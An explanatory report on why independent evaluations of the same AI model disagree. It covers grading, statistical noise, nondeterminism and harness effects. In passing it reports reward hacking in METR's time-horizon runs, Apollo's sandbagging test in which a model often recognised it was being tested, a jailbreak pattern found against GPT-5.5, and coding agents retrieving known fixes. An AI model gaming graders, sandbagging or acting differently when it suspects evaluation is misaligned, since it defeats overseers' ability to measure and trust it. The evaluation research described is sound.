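# Why independent evaluations of the same AI model disagree, and what has been done about it

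## Third-party evaluation and how agreement is measured

In the autumn of 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B the same test of school mathematics. The American institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024).

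All three were doing third-party evaluation, which means testing an AI model that someone else developed. Governments do a good deal of this testing. CEPA, a think tank, counts nine countries and the European Union as founders of an international network of government evaluation institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own. The British institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) aims to give governments an empirical picture of how safe the most capable systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Private organizations also evaluate models. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can finish unaided. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and Epoch AI runs difficult benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Consulting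 firms have joined them, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio.

Developers use evaluation results to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes the usual procedure. A developer sets capability thresholds in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Outside evaluators can check the work at both stages. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reports that since GPT-4 it has given outside testers early versions of its models before release. It also asks outsiders to review its methods, and has had biology experts judge how far a model could help a novice.

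Regulators and customers also read evaluation results. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. (This is guidance for third-party evaluators from NAAIMES, the current name of the institutes' network.) Businesses want the results so they can decide whether and how to adopt a model.

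Outside testing is still the smaller part of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

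The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines whether companies and policymakers act on evaluation findings, covering 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of these it found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Policymakers had documented some use of 40 out of 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. Companies may well have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so these figures give only a lower bound on the influence of outside testing.

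### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The evaluation has six steps, and a second evaluator with the same question could reasonably choose differently at each one.

The evaluator first chooses the *items*, the individual questions or tasks. To do this, the evaluator must decide exactly what to measure, which specialists call the *construct*. "Skill at attacking networks" could mean knowing about software flaws, finding new ones, or chaining several together into a complete intrusion, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. NAAIMES advises evaluators to write down the definition beforehand, inspect existing test items by hand, and check that the items are neither too easy nor too hard to separate one model from another. A high score may also reflect memory if the items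 or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called *contamination*.

The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. It may contain only instructions or include several worked examples, and it may tell the model to reason step by step. Evaluators often try several versions, because a model can fail a task simply by misreading or refusing it. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to reveal what a model can do. How much of it evaluators do depends on their judgement and budget.

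The evaluator then runs the model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Early evaluations hardly needed one, since the model received a question and returned an answer. A model attacking a network has to issue commands, read the results, and keep track of what it has tried, perhaps over hundreds of steps. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. The evaluator also sets a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write on one task before the harness stops it.

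After the run, a *grader* decides whether each output counts as a success. The grader can be a program that compares an answer with a key, a second AI model (an AI judge), or a person working from a rubric, a set of written scoring criteria. For the network task, a program might check whether the model retrieved a secret file. This check is quick and consistent, but the model may have found the file through a mistake in the test environment without breaking into anything. Gaining credit through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend is called *reward hacking*, and it can change results substantially. According to OpenAI, METR first measured GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a given reliability, at about 13 hours. After METR's reviewers read the runs and discounted the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate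 fell to about 6 hours.

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the grades into one figure. Suppose a model attempts every task three times and succeeds exactly once on each. Its average success rate is 33%, but it solved 100% of the tasks at least once. Both figures are correct, and an evaluator worried about a patient attacker who can pay for repeated attempts would have good reason to prefer the second. The combined figure can also depend on how evaluators treat doubtful runs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it had treated some of the runs.

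The last step is to draw a conclusion from the results. A success rate on forty practice networks describes only those networks, so a claim about real ones needs further argument. OpenAI distinguishes an *evaluation*, which is a single test, from an *assessment*, which is a broader judgement that draws on tests, documents, interviews and other relevant evidence. Assessments leave the most room for honest disagreement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company's internal evidence. They still found that much of the confidential material allowed several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

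### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Evaluators put three rather different questions to a model, and a disagreement between two of them means something different in each case.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For dangerous abilities, evaluators usually want the model's best performance, so they try hard to elicit it and may ask the developer for a version with its protections removed. If one team reports 40% and another 60% on the same tasks, the higher figure is more informative as long as the successes are genuine, because each success shows that the model can do the task. The lower figure may only show that the first team used a weaker harness. When evaluators want to rank models against each other, they instead hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and accept that a standard harness may suit some models better than others. Evaluators with these different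 aims can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

Safeguard evaluations test a model's training to refuse harmful requests and the filters and monitors that its developer adds. Evaluators attack these protections and often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that a grader counts as successful. One attack that works matters more than many that fail. According to OpenAI, when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden content from the model across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to reapply the pattern at every turn. Another team that tried only simple prompts might have found the same safeguards solid, and its result would be correct for those prompts.

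*Propensity evaluations* measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way without being asked, for example to deceive its user. They are the hardest evaluations to interpret. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose, by giving it questions in a setting where high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model kept answering correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs in its written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. One evaluator could take this as evidence that the model does not sandbag, while another could object that the behaviour of a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. More elicitation might settle such a disagreement about a capability, but a propensity has no ceiling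 to look for, only a rate that varies with the situation. OpenAI's playbook excludes propensity claims for now, on the grounds that the effect of harness choices on them needs more work.

Other forms of testing include *uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. In all of them, evaluators need a way to express how closely their results agree.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

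Most of the vocabulary comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and long predates language models. The standard reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains.

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions. JCGM's entry *repeatability condition of measurement* lists these as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short period. For an AI evaluation, this would mean one team running the same items on the same version of a model, with the same prompts, harness and grader, within a few days.

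*Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different evaluators test the same model. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) includes different locations, operators and measuring systems among the conditions for assessing it, and allows procedures to differ too. Chemists sometimes call it "between-laboratory precision", which is perhaps a clearer name. The IUPAC Gold Book lists that term as a synonym under *measurement reproducibility*.

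Good repeatability does not guarantee reproducibility. Suppose one team runs a 100-item test five times and gets 61, 64, 62, 63 and 60 correct, while another team, using its own harness, gets 72, 70, 73, 71 and 69. Each team's results stay within four points, but their averages, 62 and 71, are nine points apart. Neither team could have discovered this gap by repeating its own test. The 2024 mathematics test showed a similar pattern. The American and British institutes reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, much too small to explain the gap between their scores and Singapore's 89.9%, which rose to 96.2% after the three institutes compared their code.

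AI evaluators use "repeatable" and "reproducible" more loosely than metrologists do. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement among the network's members that evaluations should be "repeatable", so that others can replicate the results. A metrologist would call that reproducibility. The loose usage matters because some replications are more demanding than others. A second team that gets the same score by running the first team's code has confirmed that the code runs as described, but any errors in the code carry over. Getting the same score with new code, written from a description of the method, is much better evidence. JCGM recommends stating which conditions changed between measurements and which did not. Without that information, a claim to have "reproduced" an AI evaluation is hard to weigh.

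Other fields deliberately check reproducibility through *interlaboratory comparisons*. According to the IUPAC Gold Book, a coordinator sends the same or similar samples to several laboratories with instructions, collects and evaluates their results, and reports back to them. Accredited laboratories are expected to take part where a suitable scheme exists. The closest counterpart in AI is the joint testing exercise, in which several institutes test the same models together to compare and improve their methods.

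Agreement of any kind is separate from *validity*, which is whether an evaluation measures what its authors claim it measures. Evaluators can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If the answer key for a 100-question test contains ten mistakes, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90 in every laboratory. Contaminated items can also inflate the score by the same amount for every team. NAAIMES distinguishes construct validity (whether the test captures the ability in question) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones), and high agreement between laboratories establishes neither.

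The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) makes the same division in its title. *Precision* is how close results are to one another, and it includes repeatability and reproducibility. *Trueness* is how close their average is to an accepted reference value. A chemist can often check trueness with a sample of known composition. AI evaluators have little equivalent, because no model comes with a certified level of skill at attacking networks. They can measure precision fairly directly, but they rely on argument and indirect evidence for validity.

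### Agreement between graders

*Inter-rater agreement* measures how often different graders give the same verdict on the same output, so it concerns only the grading step, whereas repeatability and reproducibility concern whole results. A verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless" is a category with no numerical value, and metrology has only recently begun to give such properties more attention. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) adds a chapter on them. Statisticians and psychologists had already developed measures of agreement for such categories.

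The simplest is the percentage of outputs on which two graders agree. Its weakness is that graders agree on some outputs by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the agreement two graders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

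Suppose two graders read the same 100 responses from a model and sort them as follows.

| | Grader B: harmful | Grader B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Grader A: harmless** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Two graders who label the same 100 responses agree that 5 are harmful and 85 are harmless, so observed agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random, still calling 10% of responses harmful and 90% harmless. Both would say "harmful" in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and "harmless" in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

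The raw figure of 90% overstates how well the graders agree, because harmful responses are rare and nearly all the agreement is on harmless ones, which are easy to grade. The graders agreed on only 5 of the 15 responses that at least one of them called harmful. If grader B had marked all 100 responses harmless without reading them, B would still have agreed with A on 90%, but kappa would have been 0. If harmful and harmless verdicts had been equally common, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

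Both graders in the table report an attack success rate of 10%, but each rejected half of the responses that the other called harmful. Anyone who compared only the headline figures would miss this disagreement. Equal rates are weak evidence that graders agree on individual responses, so evaluators who want to measure that agreement have to compare verdicts output by output.

Kappa depends on the material as much as on the graders. Two graders might each recognise 90% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the responses in a set are harmful, they agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% are harmful, they agree 90% of the time but kappa drops to 0.41, even though their skill is the same. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless harmful outputs were about equally common in each, which readers can check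 if the reports include the full table of verdicts.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction when three or more graders judge each output. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even when some verdicts are missing. On a graded scale, it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

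## Chance variation between repeated runs

Two evaluators who make all the same choices can still publish different scores, because a language model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The size of the gap that chance alone can produce depends mostly on the number of questions and how consistently the model answers each one. It helps to know that size before attributing a gap to prompts, software or graders.

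### The standard error and its two sources

A test contains only a small selection of the questions its authors could have written, and another selection would have been slightly easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the resulting uncertainty in the score "data noise". The score is also uncertain because the model's answers to the same question vary, which the paper calls "prediction noise".

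The usual measure of uncertainty is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the value that endless repetition would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply such statistics to language models. For n unrelated questions, of which the model answers a share p correctly in one run:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

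Suppose a model takes a 198-question test. It always gets 140 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 38 right half the time. On average it gets 159 right, or about 80%, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

Both sources contribute to that figure. The 38 unsteady questions behave like coin tosses, so the number of correct answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(38 × 0.25), about 3.1 questions or 1.6 points. The selection of questions contributes another 2.4 points. (Independent errors add as squares, so together they come to 2.8 points and not 4.0.)

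If two evaluators use the same 198 questions and those questions happen to suit the model, both scores go up. The scores can then differ by chance only because some of the model's answers change between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.6 × √2, or 2.2 points, so it stays within 4.3 points 95% of the time. If each evaluator averages eight runs, that limit shrinks by a factor of √8, to 1.5 points.

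| Points, in the worked example | One run each | Eight runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from varying answers | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard error from selection of questions | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total standard error of one evaluator's score | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 95% limit on the gap, same questions | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% limit on the gap, separately drawn questions | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Ordinary error bars can therefore mislead anyone comparing two evaluators. Suppose one reports 80% and the other 74% on the same questions, each with a standard error of about 3 points. That gap would be unremarkable if each had drawn its own questions, but on shared questions it is larger than chance would normally produce, so something else about the two tests probably differed.

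Results for individual questions would show more than the totals do. If the second evaluator's model kept failing ten of the 140 questions that the first evaluator's model always answered correctly, chance would be a poor explanation, whatever the totals were. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends this question-by-question approach, called *paired comparison*, for comparing two models. It can reveal differences several times smaller than a comparison of totals can.

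The American standards agency NIST treats the two kinds of uncertainty more formally. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions of that kind. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives error bars that are too wide, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which a fixed test doesn't have. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator checking another's score on the same test needs benchmark accuracy, while a regulator asking whether a model is good at chemistry needs generalized accuracy.

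Keller and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate the two sources of variation in results from 22 language models. A group of these models averaged roughly 83% on both of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. But the models' results on each table question varied less between runs, while their average scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating the test would therefore do more to steady the score on the logic tasks.

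### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In practice, runs differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and every run should be identical.

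This variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. It gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1.

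A server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference may be enough to swap them, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several processors and models, and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

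Thinking Machines Lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same.

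Researchers disagree somewhat about the mechanism. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) pointed to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this hardly matters when a model generates text, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on one processor with the same data always gives exactly the same result. Both groups identify rounding as the underlying problem and find that batch size matters.

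Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores varied when they ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on the 30 problems and about 0.1 points on the 500. The AIME'24 figure is large partly because each problem is worth 3.3 points, and partly because a changed token has more opportunity to alter the answer in a long chain of reasoning. Larger models may behave differently.

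Making runs exactly repeatable slows them down. Yuan and colleagues say that 32-bit arithmetic doubles both memory use and running time. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34%. An evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's servers usually cannot make these changes.

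Exact repetition lets a second team confirm a result and makes bugs easier to trace, but its value for evaluation is also limited. If a model is almost equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer to a question, exact repetition produces the same answer every time, and the score doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Averaging many randomly sampled runs addresses this problem. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling with the same reasoning model on AIME'24, the standard deviation between hardware set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up to 0.4 with 64. Their first recommendation, for anyone with enough computing power, is to run the model several times with some randomness and report the average with error bars.

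### Epoch AI's tests on GPQA-Diamond

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same number as in the worked example. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on it with different prompts and temperatures, since evaluators' standard software packages differ in both. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference Epoch did not consider statistically significant with so few questions.

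Epoch found that scores varied over a similar range even when it kept the implementation the same. This is more persuasive than its point about the number of questions, because every setting used the same questions. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to attribute the spread to the prompt or the temperature, although an effect of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch notes that evaluators usually run benchmarks like this one 8 to 32 times and average the results.

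In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores with published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral had endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%. For each model, Epoch calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone caused the difference. The lowest was 0.32, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overestimate scores systematically.

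That test was rather lenient because Epoch's standard errors, 2.0 to 3.2 points, are about as large as the selection of 198 questions would produce, even though the developers reported results on the same benchmark. A stricter test would count only the variation between runs, in both Epoch's and the developers' results. If Llama's answers varied about as much as those in the worked example, chance could easily explain a gap of 2.8 points between two single runs, but would be unlikely to explain the same gap between two averages of eight runs.

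Six of the seven self-reported scores were also higher than Epoch's. If each were equally likely to fall above or below, six or more would be higher about one time in sixteen, so this is only weak evidence of a small upward bias. The evidence against large exaggeration is much stronger, at least for these models on this benchmark, because none of the eight gaps reached three points.

### Single-try and consistent accuracy

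An average over many runs also hides whether the model gets the same question right every time, which matters to users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted every prompt six times.

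The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The five averaged 85.8% on this measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts it only sometimes answered correctly.

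The consistent scores would have been much lower if the errors had been spread evenly over all prompts and runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, was right on 96.8% of single tries, so it would have got sixteen out of sixteen on only about 59% of prompts. It reached 83.4% because its errors were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

Requiring consistency also magnifies differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points on consistency. Uncertainty grows too, with a 95% margin for GPT-6 Astra of 1.6 points on single-try accuracy and 5.8 on consistency. Evaluators who report consistency should therefore expect larger chance disagreements unless they run more trials. The absolute figures are a poor guide to everyday use because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made at least one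 model fail.

### Agent tasks

Chance matters most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools to finish a task. Such tasks are expensive to build and run, so an evaluation may contain only a few dozen.

Suppose a model always completes ten of an evaluation's 40 tasks, never completes another ten, and completes each of the other twenty half the time. Its average score is 50%, with a standard error of 7.9 points. If two evaluators each ran the 40 tasks once, their scores would be within about 15 points, or six tasks, of each other 95% of the time. Each evaluator would need about thirteen runs to reduce that margin to 4.3 points, as in the 198-question example.

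Long tasks also give small early differences more time to grow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, describes one task on which the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, even though the testers reset the software to the same state each time. Variation was greatest on complex tasks involving several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

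Larger sets of tasks reduce this variation but do not eliminate it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise.

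A *power analysis* calculates how much data an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the 500-task study found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Few evaluators could run a test 36 times when each attempt takes hours.

Official guidance now recommends repeated runs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to run several trials per item, to use power analysis when choosing the number of items, and to report standard errors or intervals with every result. It lets evaluators set the number of trials according to their budget. It excludes agent evaluations from its scope, though it says many of the same practices apply to them. For agents, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several independent runs per task. They also suggest publishing both the share of tasks that a model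 completes at least once in a given number of attempts and the share that it completes every time.

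## Prompts, settings and agent software

Repeating a test averages out chance variation, but not differences in how two evaluators set it up. They may use the same public test items and still give the model different instructions, tools and working time. Prompt wording now makes little difference to the strongest models' scores on simple question-and-answer tests, but on agent tasks the choice of harness or token budget can change a score by tens of points.

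### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA-Diamond provides only questions, each with four possible answers. Evaluators have to add the rest of the prompt, and most take it from a public software library. Epoch AI compared the prompt templates in four of these libraries.

| Library | Request to reason | Form of the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | "Let's think step by step" | Not specified | None | 0 |
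| OpenAI's simple-evals | "Think step by step before answering" | Last line gives "Answer:" and a letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | Final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | "Think step by step before answering" | Last line gives "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the question. Simple-evals and openbench use the same wording for the question, but only openbench keeps the system message for reasoning models, so these models receive different text from each.

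Small differences like these caused a public dispute in 2023. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far below Meta's own figure on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To find out why, Hugging Face ran three public versions of the test code on the same models (*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*).

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Original code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's code |
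|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The three versions used nearly the same prompts. Each put five worked examples before the question to show the model what an answer should look like. EleutherAI's version added the word "Choices" and left out an opening line that named the subject.

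The three versions differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else, such as "Zygote" (Hugging Face's example). HELM let the model write its answer, so "Zygote" would have counted as wrong. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and its sentence.

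Scoring the full sentences probably caused most of the gap, because the two versions that relied on single letters agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models tested. Hugging Face did not, however, vary the prompt and the scoring method separately. The ranking also changed between versions. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by eight points under the original code but lost by four under EleutherAI's. Volunteers later rewrote EleutherAI's code to match the original.

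Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models took standardisation further in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It gave all the major models except Claude the same prompts, with the same five examples per subject, and published every raw prompt and prediction, so anyone who doubts a score can trace it to individual questions.

Prompt wording has become less important since then, at least on tests of this kind. Epoch found no clear effect of prompt or temperature on GPQA-Diamond when it tested gpt-oss, and the government institutes also found only weak prompt effects in their third joint exercise. A likely reason is that reasoning models work through a problem before answering, whether or not they are prompted to. Epoch warns that prompts can still strongly affect results on agent tasks, where they also include instructions for using tools and organising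 the work.

Reasoning models have a newer setting, *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. Two evaluations from 2026 handled it differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used high settings and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned to turn reasoning on but left it off for all five models because costs rose unpredictably in trial runs. Each study applied its choice consistently, but comparing scores across the two as though only the models differed would make little sense.

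### What a harness adds

The simplest common harness is a loop called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, gets the result and acts again. In METR's more elaborate Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best-rated action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial coding agents that use much longer prompts and keep to-do lists for long tasks.

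The tools a model is given can change what an evaluation measures. A coding agent with access to the internet or the project's change history may find the existing fix for the fault it is supposed to repair, in which case its score partly reflects how well it searches. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, had retrieved the fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the change history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

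Some tasks produce more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the amount it can take in at once. Many harnesses now use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues had the model write a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 performs better on the company's simulated networks with compaction than without it, so an evaluator whose harness lacks the feature would underestimate the model's ability to carry out long attacks.

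Retries can raise scores considerably. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. Compared with the first submission alone, this added 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was correct and 9 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for a doctor or lawyer asking a difficult question.

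The harness also needs a rule for when to stop, which may be a limit on tokens, turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt after three equivalent submissions in a row to avoid wasting tokens. For the runs without feedback, they also calculated scores using only the first or last submission, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

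### How much the harness changes the score

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch reports that changing the harness alone moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both differences are well above the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. Harness changes can also shift one evaluator's scores over time. Epoch substantially upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable.

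Changing the harness can also change how far apart models appear to be. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in two harnesses: Codex and Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line.

| SWE-Bench Pro accuracy (%) | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
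| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 13 points in Terminus-2 and by less than 3 in Codex. A buyer deciding whether the smallest model is good enough could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the two results.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) built standard harnesses to compare models fairly. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the standard harness and 78% in Claude Code. Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 51% in the standard harness and almost ten points lower in Claude Code. With only about 40 tasks, chance could explain a ten-point difference between single runs, but it could hardly explain a difference of 36 points.

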